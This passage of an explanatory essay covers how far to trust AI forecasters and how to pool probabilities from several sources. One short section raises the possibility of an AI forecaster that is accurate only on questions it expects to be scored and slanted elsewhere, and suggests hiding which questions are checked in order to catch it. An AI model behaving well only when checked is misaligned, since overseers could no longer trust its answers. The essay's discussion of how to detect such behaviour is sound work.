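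Large profits are another sign that prices can be wrong. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. People hear about him because he won, and many others with similar plans presumably lost money. Still, luck alone is a poor explanation for a gain that large if it came from hundreds of separate bets. His gain is compatible with ForecastBench's finding that hardly anyone beats the market, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench's participants have to answer every question. Half of its market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to correct. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat this because his system had already made the easy profits.

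### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argued that most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves and cannot be removed, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

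The results so far are consistent with this prediction. In FutureEval, the contest closest to the comparison they had in mind, a team of trained people did as well as a team of the best bots. In the Cup, the bots beat individuals of mixed ability. The prediction is harder to refute because neither contest is limited to geopolitics and many good human forecasters now use AI in their research.

The trend is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI team went from 20 points behind to level in about a year. If people are near the limit, the bots' scores should now flatten out. They changed by only one point from spring to summer, but the margin of error is too wide to call that a plateau. A true AI lead of five points would usually not be statistically significant in one season, but combining four seasons would cut the margin of error to about three points. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral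 Codex Ten and generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, said in July that he couldn't find a decisive argument against their prediction. He expects two more years of results to settle it.

### Reliability varies by task

An AI system's forecasting record is weak evidence of how well it does other work. In the 2026 hurricane season up to September 6, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, but the two were about equal on storm strength (Michael Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). The center's forecasters use the model, and AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that they rank it among their best tools. They could have matched its path forecasts by copying them, so their larger errors may come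 from relying on the model too little, though part of one season contains few storms.

In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right. The researchers first marked several of these wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

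Chatbots did much worse on practical questions about voting before the November 2026 US elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, in which 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the public website. Voters can find the same facts on an election office's site in a few minutes.

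Judging research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, 60% is less than two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. The third, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a later version of the model that solved the physics problems.

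The differences are probably due in part to how easily people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A storm's position and the result of a calculation are easy to check, so developers can train and test models on thousands of them. Voting rules also have right answers, but they vary by place and year, and a model may state last year's rule as fluently as the current one. Nobody knows yet which safety proposals would have worked. Models' answers about them are graded against expert opinion, so a model could lose points for being right when the experts were wrong.

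### Rare and distant events

Forecasting tournaments mostly cover events a few weeks or months away, and the Cup's horizon is four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI systems when events are years away, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

A little evidence suggests that people's skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges, at least within one subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

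Forecasts of rare events, whether short-term or long-term, are difficult to test. Suppose a source gave a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, and none of them happened. The chance of that result was 61% if the source's 1% was accurate, and 22% if such events really happen 3% of the time. The record favours 1% over 3% by a factor of less than three, and it would take many hundreds of such forecasts to distinguish the two rates with confidence.

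A good record on one kind of question may also not carry over to a slightly different kind. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if the Democrats win. An Astral Codex Ten post reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

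### What superforecasters missed about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four months of forecasting and debate about the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, in the hope that the better arguments would win. But the two groups' forecasts converged little, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, which gives the final median estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

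Nobody will be able to score those numbers for decades, if ever. But the institute had also asked shorter-term questions, and by mid-2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall but differed on AI. Superforecasters had given the AI advances that did occur an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

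Judging forecasters only on events that happened favours those who give high probabilities, since someone who gave every possible breakthrough a 90% chance would look best. A fair comparison would also include the advances that didn't arrive. Still, Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year since. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them on September 8, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

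How much superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress should lower trust in them depends on whether they made many mistakes or one. Experts gave the advances about 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. If four such advances were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 40. If they all followed from a single surprise, that AI in general improved faster than expected, the factor stays near 2.5. Some of the forecasting researchers Alexander spoke to prefer the single-surprise explanation and expect forecasts to do better in future. Others suspect the superforecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly. That may be the wrong approach to a technology improving this quickly.

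Neither reading shows who is right about extinction. The experts' better record is on how fast AI improves, and someone could be right about that and still misjudge how dangerous the resulting AI will be.

### The treaty forecasts

Alexander ran into this problem himself when he asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty that slows down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These numbers were unwelcome because the movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was too unlike the ones these systems are good at, and kept hoping for a treaty. He admitted that this looked like the stubbornness he was predicting in the same essay, where he wrote that other people would refuse to trust AI forecasters.

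He has a reasonable case for discounting the forecasts. They are about an unprecedented agreement on the technology that good forecasters have been most wrong about, and no one can tell from a tournament record whether a system's 1% should have been 5%. The two systems agree, but this is weaker evidence than if two people working separately had agreed, because both systems run on similar language models.

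The case for rejecting the forecasts outright is weaker. Forecasters got the speed of AI progress wrong, but a treaty depends mainly on diplomacy, where past frequencies have been a decent guide. Faster progress might frighten governments into signing, or make them keener to win the race. Alexander could usefully ask whether he would also have rejected a forecast of 40%.

Suppose he would put the probability of the treaty at 20% on his own, and thinks there is an even chance that the systems' skill carries over to this question. If it does, he should say about 2%, and if it doesn't, he should say 20%. His answer should then be the average of the two, about 11%. He should stay at 20% only if he is certain that their skill doesn't carry over.

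He could accept a low probability and still work for the treaty. A project with a 2% chance of success can be worth funding if success would matter enough, and the campaign may change the odds.

### Bias where nobody keeps score

A good record makes it unlikely that a source is simply bad at forecasting. But a source that is accurate on questions that can be checked and slanted on the rest would have the same record as one that is accurate on everything, so no number of scored predictions is enough to distinguish them.

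Such a slant doesn't require any intention to deceive. Developers can correct a forecasting system's political leanings on election results by grading it against outcomes. They have no outcome to grade against when the question is whether immigration is good for a society over several decades, so the system's answer may still reflect its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its replies. Similarly, a human pundit may learn to be careful about elections because viewers remember them, but face no consequences for being wrong about the long-run effects of a tax.

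Alexander hopes forecasting could give AI systems a legitimate way to hold opinions. Developers would choose the method that predicts best on scored questions, then use it to answer controversial ones. This seems better than letting a company or government choose the opinions directly. But if two systems tie on the scored questions and disagree about immigration, the scores can't show which to believe.

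A source's record is still of some use in judging its answers to questions that weren't scored. Reading evidence carefully and noticing how often similar things have happened help with both kinds of question, and most sources don't have a separate method for claims nobody will check. A record should carry over best when the source has no reason, in its training or its interests, to answer unscored questions differently.

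### Checks that remain

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. If a source gives a 3% chance to a verified US–China treaty on AI by 2035 and a 2% chance to any US–China treaty on AI by then, at least one number must be wrong, because every verified treaty is also a treaty. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) automates this test by asking an AI system logically related questions and measuring how much a gambler could win from the contradictions. Systems that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. But a source can pass the test and still be wrong, for example by underestimating the chance of every kind of treaty by the same proportion.

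People who disagree about a distant event can test their views sooner with a short-range proxy, an earlier event that is more likely if one of them is right. Suppose there is an 80% chance of formal talks on verification within two years if a treaty is coming by 2035, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20% for the treaty should rise to 50% if the talks take place and fall to about 6% if they don't. The two sides have to agree on the 80% and 20% beforehand, or the side that loses can say that the talks never mattered.

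Proxies can also be used to test a source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists this as one purpose of the tournament's short-term questions, which let researchers see whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risks. Because only 38 questions have been answered so far, many of them about related events, much of the difference between two people's scores will be luck.

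For questions about cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Nobody can rerun a real election to see what the other party would have done to the economy, but researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them score an AI system's claims about what would have happened otherwise. Freeciv is much simpler than an economy, but the researchers are betting that the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones will be similar in both.

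A tester can also conceal which questions will be scored. A historian with unpublished archives could mix questions the archives answer with questions nobody can answer, and check whether the source leans the same way on both. This is the most direct test for a source that behaves well only when checked, but it fails if the source can guess which questions have answers.

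## Combining several sources into one probability

A listener with several good sources can combine them instead of picking one. Suppose a hospital manager is estimating the chance that next winter's flu season will be worse than the last. An AI system gives 80%, a specialist 60% and a forecasting crowd 70%. The public health agency gives only a base rate of 50%, because half of past seasons were worse than the one before. An opinion pool is a formula that turns several probabilities into one, and common pools give results from 65% to 93% for these four numbers.

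### From 65% to 93%

The plain average of the four numbers is 65%.

The next pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. The four probabilities correspond to odds of 4:1, 1.5:1, 2.33:1 and 1:1. Their product is 14, and the fourth root of 14 is about 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 66%. Averaging the log odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) gives the same result. Log odds suit this purpose because, under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

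Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast further from its starting point, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. The average log odds here are 0.66. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.99, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

Finally, the manager could start from even odds and treat all four numbers as independent evidence. Multiplying the odds then gives 14 to 1, or a probability of 93%.

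| Pool | Result | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 65% | One source is right and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 66% | The sources saw mostly the same evidence, or all overstate what they have |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 73% | The sources' evidence overlaps only in part |
| Multiplied odds | 93% | Each source is calibrated and has separate evidence, and the prior is 50% |

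The last three pools raise the same product, 14, to a power (0.25, 0.375 or 1). Choosing among them means deciding how much new evidence each source adds.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated pairs of sources to measure how much less accurate the combined probability is when the wrong pooling rule is used. In one simulation, a question about "Cambridge" might mean the English city or the American one, and each source gives the right probability for one of them. In another, the sources have independent evidence. The third also has independent evidence, but both sources report log odds twice as large as they should. The table gives each pool's improvement in log score over always saying 50%, as a share of the best possible improvement.

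| Situation | Average | Geometric mean | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source describes one of two equally likely cases | 100% | 97% | −42% |
| Independent evidence, log odds doubled | 96% | 100% | 69% |
| Independent evidence, accurately reported | 79% | 83% | 100% |

Averaging loses about a fifth of the value of independent evidence, but multiplying odds when the evidence isn't independent gives worse results than having no evidence. The geometric mean is close to the best method in both cases, so it is a sensible default for someone who can't tell whether the evidence is independent.

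Tammet and colleagues also prove that, with two sources, these three pools always fall on the same side of 50%, so counting right and wrong answers can't show which is better. The difference matters when a decision has another threshold. If the manager would open an extra ward at 70%, only the last two pools in the example are high enough.

### Probabilities or log odds

The average and the geometric mean differ by only one percentage point here because no source is close to certain. If the AI's estimate had been 99.99% instead of 80%, the average would have risen to 70% and the geometric mean to 93%.

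*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which near-certainty deserves this much influence. A monster is under one of three beds. One expert looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives almost no chance to the bed they checked and about 50% to each of the others. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed 50%, even though together the experts have nearly ruled out the other two. Taking the geometric mean instead gives the third bed about 95%.

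The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that one unreliable source can move the geometric mean arbitrarily far by claiming to be certain. It also objects that averaging log odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

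A commenter on the essay simulated experts who had followed the same developing story but stopped at different times. Averaging their log odds did better, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts with later news. The choice of averaging method therefore depends on why a source's forecast is extreme. An AI's 99.99% should dominate the combined estimate if the AI has found the official result, but not if it gives such numbers out of habit.

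### How far to extremize, and from where

Neyman explains the case for extremizing with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss. If both have seen the same practice toss land heads, each gives heads a 67% chance, which is also the right combined forecast. If each has seen a different practice toss land heads, each still says 67%, but the right combined forecast is 75%. The average is too cautious because it reflects only one of the two tosses.

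Multiplying the odds would give 80%, which is too high. The two tosses help predict tomorrow's only by giving information about the coin's bias, so they aren't independent evidence about tomorrow's result. The right extremizing factor is about 1.58, between 1 for identical evidence and 2 for two fully independent sources.

The starting point for extremizing matters too. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) considers a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so extremizing should raise the forecast above 30%. Applying a factor of 1.5 from the base rate gives 36%, but applying it from 50% lowers the forecast to 22%. Multiplying odds needs a similar correction because each source's odds already include the base rate. Unless the base rate is 50%, the extra copies have to be divided out.

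This suggests that the manager shouldn't have counted the agency's 50% as a fourth opinion. The other three would have said 50% too before they looked at any evidence, so including it pulls the combined estimate back towards 50%. The geometric mean of the other three is 71%. Most of the 1.5 factor in the example only offset that pull, since a factor of 1.125 applied to those three alone would have given the same 73%.

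The right factor depends on how much the sources' evidence overlaps, which the manager usually doesn't know. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the method with the best guaranteed performance. Someone with all the experts' evidence would improve on the base rate by some amount, and they scored each method by the share of that improvement it achieves in the worst case. With three experts, following one at random guarantees 33%, averaging guarantees 52%, and extremizing the average away from a known base rate guarantees 60%. The best factor approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If the base rate is unknown, no method can guarantee much more than averaging does. The results require, roughly, that each extra expert's evidence adds less than the last. They also apply to plain averages, so using √3 on log odds is a reasonable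 guess that the paper doesn't prove.

Extremizing has worked well with human forecasters. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremized average of log odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common pooling methods. According to Neyman, extremizing by a factor of about 2 did well on these data.

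Pushing an average away from 50% has had mixed results with AI. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), averaging ten runs of one AI system on each question gave a Brier score of 0.1140, and pushing that average away from 50% by a factor of √3 improved it to 0.1076. Ten runs of one system share most of their knowledge, so this improvement probably came from correcting the system's tendency to hedge towards 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested this type of correction on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. The correction made its Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. Anyone who has a source's past forecasts should use them to choose the factor. Without them, a factor close to 1 is safer for AI.

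### Why the average beats a typical source

Averaging has one advantage that holds whatever the sources know. Call the sources' estimates x₁ to xₙ, their average m and the truth y. Then:

(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of opinions. To prove it, write each error xᵢ − y as (xᵢ − m) + (m − y) and square it:

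(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaging over the sources removes the middle term, because the differences from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

If the flu season turns out worse, the four sources' Brier scores are 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.135. The variance of their forecasts is 0.0125. Subtracting this from the average gives the 65% forecast's Brier score, 0.1225, which matches the square of its error, 0.35.

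So the average always does at least as well as a source picked at random, and better whenever the sources disagree. It can still do worse than the best source, and here it does worse than the AI. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because adding someone who guesses wildly increases the average error as well as the spread.

Combining sources improves accuracy only slightly when they make the same mistakes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the averaged forecasts of several language models had a Brier score of 0.266 on 208 questions, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Allowing for shared mistakes requires estimating how dependent the sources are.

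### Cooke's classical model

Counting all sources equally seems wasteful if some are better than others. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their answers to test questions. It is meant for estimating quantities, such as how far a pollutant will spread. A typical panel has about 11 experts and 14 test questions from their field. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that, by their estimate, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark out four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

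The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least as much by chance. On 20 test questions, an expert scores 1 if the true values fall into their four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. An overconfident expert, with 5 true values in each range, scores about 0.0001. Experts who give narrower ranges get a higher information score. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the model can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Information scores usually differ by much less than calibration scores, so an expert can't make up for overconfidence by giving narrow ranges.

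Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, scored combined forecasts the same way as individual experts. For eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident disperses, weighting the experts by performance scored 0.44, weighting them equally scored 0.13, and the best single expert scored 0.17. For five property investment managers, performance weighting scored 0.28 and equal weighting 0.02, but performance weighting had given one manager all the weight. Both comparisons used the same questions that were used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

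Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that performance weights also do better than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Across 49 panels, the average error was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. Both figures come from combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty and taking the middle of the result. Averaging the experts' best guesses instead gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value, because a few guesses were wrong by many orders of magnitude. How people combine estimates can therefore matter far more than how they weight them, at least for quantities with no upper limit. The manager faces less of this danger because a probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

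### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights are often nearly as accurate as the best possible weights, and they can be much more accurate than badly chosen ones. For example, if two sources with independent errors have average squared errors of 100 and 120, equal weights give an expected squared error of 55. The best possible weights, about 55% and 45%, reduce it only to 54.5. Someone relying on a short record might give 75% of the weight to the better source, which raises the error to 64, or to the worse source, which raises it to 74. Telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions, so equal weights are usually better when the record covers only 20 or 30, unless one source is obviously much worse than the rest.

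Learned weights can do better than equal weights when forecasters have long records. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined pairs of AI forecasters and compared each pair with the best single model outside it on the same questions. They learned the weights from about half of the shared questions, at least 500 in each case, and tested them on the other half. With learned weights, 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with equal weights. The split was random, so closely related questions could land in both halves and make the learned weights look better than they are. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought no consistent improvement.

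A less accurate source can deserve a lot of weight if its mistakes differ from those of the more accurate one. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the market price was more accurate than Alur and colleagues' AI system, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126. The best combination gave the AI about a third of the weight and scored 0.106. On an easier set of market questions, the AI was more accurate than the price, and combining the two did slightly worse than using the AI alone.

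### Learning the weights as results arrive

The multiplicative-weights algorithm avoids having to decide when a record is long enough. It starts with equal weights and changes them a little after each result:

1. Give each of the N sources a weight of 1.
2. For each question, forecast the weighted average of the sources' probabilities.
3. When the outcome is known, work out each source's loss, a penalty between 0 and 1 such as the Brier score.
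4. Multiply each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), and go on to the next question.

The learning rate η (eta) sets how quickly the weights change. For T questions, a good choice is √(8 ln N ÷ T). The algorithm then guarantees that:

average loss ≤ best source's average loss + √(ln N ÷ 2T)

With 10 sources and 1,000 questions, the last term is about 0.034.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the sources, which starts at N and can't fall below the best source's own weight. That weight is e^(−ηB), where B is the best source's total loss. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, the logarithm of the total weight falls on each question by at least η times the sources' weighted average loss, minus η²/8. By the crowd identity, the combined forecast's Brier score is no worse than that weighted average. Together, these facts give A − B ≤ (ln N) ÷ η + ηT ÷ 8, where A is the algorithm's total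 loss. The recommended η minimizes the right-hand side.

With the manager's four sources and 1,000 questions, η is about 0.105. After one bad flu season, the AI's share of the weight would rise from 25% to only 25.3%, and the agency's would fall to 24.7%. If the AI kept beating the agency by 0.05 a question, it would have 1.7 times the agency's weight after 100 questions and nearly 200 times after 1,000.

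The guarantee holds even if the sources are not independent, the future does not resemble the past, or someone chooses the outcomes to make the algorithm perform badly. But 0.034 is more than the typical difference between two good forecasters, and with 100 questions the term grows to 0.11. The Brier score allows a better guarantee. With η set to 0.5, the excess is at most 2 ln N ÷ T, or about 0.005 for 10 sources and 1,000 questions.

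The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to answer an old problem about trust. People rely on sources that have done well, but David Hume argued that nobody can show that past success will continue without assuming that the future resembles the past. Schurz's answer is meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction. A meta-inductivist watches every method whose predictions she can see, whether a scientist's or a clairvoyant's, and gives more weight to those that have been more successful. In the long run she does nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. If the clairvoyant can see the future, the meta-inductivist will end up following the clairvoyant. If success keeps passing from one method to another, no single method does very well overall, so she loses little by comparison.

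This justifies a policy for many questions, but it doesn't show that the leading source will be right about the next one. The method is guaranteed only to match the best available source, which may be poor. She also has to learn the outcomes, so it can't help with questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market can combine opinions in much the same way, weighting each trader's opinion by their money. Suppose four traders with $100 each hold the four opinions in the example, and each divides their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. This strategy maximises the long-run growth of a trader's money if their beliefs are accurate. Together, the traders put $260 on "yes" and $140 on "no". If the winning side shares the whole pot, a $1 "yes" contract costs 65 cents, the same as the plain average.

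If the season is worse, the trader who said 80% ends up with $123 and the one who said 50% with $77. On the next question, the first trader will have 31% of the money and the other 19%. This is the same change in weights that the multiplicative-weights algorithm would make with the log score and a learning rate of 1. Real traders bet in many other ways, but successful ones still tend to gain influence. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems, which place wagers along with their forecasts. The size of each wager determines the forecast's weight in either an average or a geometric mean.

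Markets have two advantages over a fixed formula. People can bet more when they know more, and anyone who notices a mistake can profit by correcting it at once. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the language models' average forecast had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), even when the market price was no more recent than the newest model's training data.

But money is an imperfect measure of knowledge, since people can get rich without being good at forecasting. If a fifth trader arrives with $10,000 and a belief of 95%, the price jumps to 94 cents, and the other four don't have enough money to bring it back down. Richer traders would correct the price for a profit in a large market, but it may stay wrong in a small one, which also makes small markets easy to manipulate. Some traders also buy for reasons other than their beliefs about the outcome. A company that would lose money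 in a bad flu season might buy "yes" contracts as insurance and willingly overpay.

Prices are also unreliable for distant, unlikely events. Suppose a "yes" contract for an event five years away costs 5 cents, and a trader knows the true chance is 1%. Buying "no" at 95 cents has an expected profit of 4 cents, or less than 1% a year. The trader would earn more from a savings account, so the price stays at 5 cents. Bets on an event such as human extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

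### Finding an informed minority

When there is no track record and no money at stake, the usual method is to go with the majority. This fails if the people who know the answer are a minority. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues devised, can sometimes find the minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted.

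For example, suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% wrongly say yes (the capital is Harrisburg). People who say yes expect 80% of others to agree. Those who say no know the mistake is easy to make, and expect 71% to say yes. The average prediction is that 77% will say yes and 23% no. Since 35% actually say no, more than predicted, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it.

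*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the version for two possible answers. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. Nobody is certain which is true, so everyone predicts that between 65% and 90% will say yes. The actual share will be 90%, above the average prediction, if the true answer is yes, and 65%, below the average prediction, if it is no. In both cases, the true answer gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted, even if it loses.

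Real people may not know how others would answer, and the method fails if their predictions are badly wrong. They can also lie about their own answers to get the result they want. When there are many options, predicting how others would rank all of them is a burden. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked for only part of each ranking and prediction, and found that even a little information about what people expected of others improved on ordinary voting.

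The hospital manager could put both questions to the forecasting crowd, in case a few members know something the rest don't. The method would choose between "worse" and "not worse" without giving a probability. There would also be less hidden knowledge to find than in the Pennsylvania survey, because a minority can already know a state capital, but nobody yet knows how bad next winter's flu will be.

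## Discounting agreement between sources that share errors

Multiplying the odds from several sources counts each one that agrees as new evidence. This would be a serious mistake with Goldman's guru, whose hundred followers repeat whatever he believes. They are exactly as accurate as he is, so anyone who weighted opinions by accuracy alone would count them as a hundred good sources.

### When another voice adds evidence

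Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what a follower's agreement is worth. Call the guru X, the follower Y and the claim H. The likelihood ratio for hearing both of them say yes is X's ratio times Y's ratio:

X's ratio = P(X says yes if H) ÷ P(X says yes if not H)

Y's ratio = P(Y says yes if H and X says yes) ÷ P(Y says yes if not H and X says yes)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so Y's ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1, and the listener's belief shouldn't change. The same is true of someone who repeats only 80% of the guru's opinions, if they are as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. Another source's agreement adds evidence only if that source would be less likely to agree if the claim were false.

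Suppose a listener starts out 30% confident in a claim, and the guru says yes to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. His yes raises the listener's confidence to 63%, and it stays there however many followers join in. Now suppose a colleague checks the guru's reasoning, and agrees with 90% of his correct yeses and 60% of his mistaken ones. She is 1.5 times as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, so her agreement raises the listener's confidence to 72%, even though she misses most of his mistakes. Agreement from a source as accurate as the guru, with entirely separate evidence, would have raised it to 87%.

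A listener therefore can't settle a dispute by counting the people on each side. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, this would not justify a novice in believing the creationists.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The number depends on the error correlation, r, which is 0 if one source's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. For n equally accurate sources, where every pair has the same r:

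Effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

To see why, suppose each source's error averages zero and has variance v. The variance of the sum of n errors is the total of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent sources has variance v ÷ m, which matches that of the n sources when m is the effective number above. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

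The table's two correlations for AI models come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). The correlation was 0.591 between answers from different models and 0.906 between repeated answers from the same model.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 30 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | None |
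| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.41 | 5 |
| 0.591 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Thirty people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 4.4 independent people, so six equally accurate independent people would do better. Thirty AI estimates whose errors correlate at 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent estimates. Most of the gain comes from the first few sources. At a correlation of 0.2, the second person adds two-thirds of an independent source, while the thirty-first adds about a sixtieth.

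The formula describes plain averages of sources that are right on average. If all the sources lean the same way by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the lean.

Human experts' errors can be strongly correlated too. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. Averaging more economists' forecasts reduced the squared error to about 80% of a single economist's for growth and 60% for inflation, with little gain after the fifth economist. By the formula, those floors equal r, so any number of economists would be worth at most 1.25 independent ones on growth and 1.67 on inflation. This doesn't show that economists copy each other, because a shock that nobody could have foreseen makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction.

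### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested over 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

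Comparing models with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models had different developers and designs. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the overlap by only about two percentage points, so switching to another company's chatbot may not provide much of a second opinion. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, since two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

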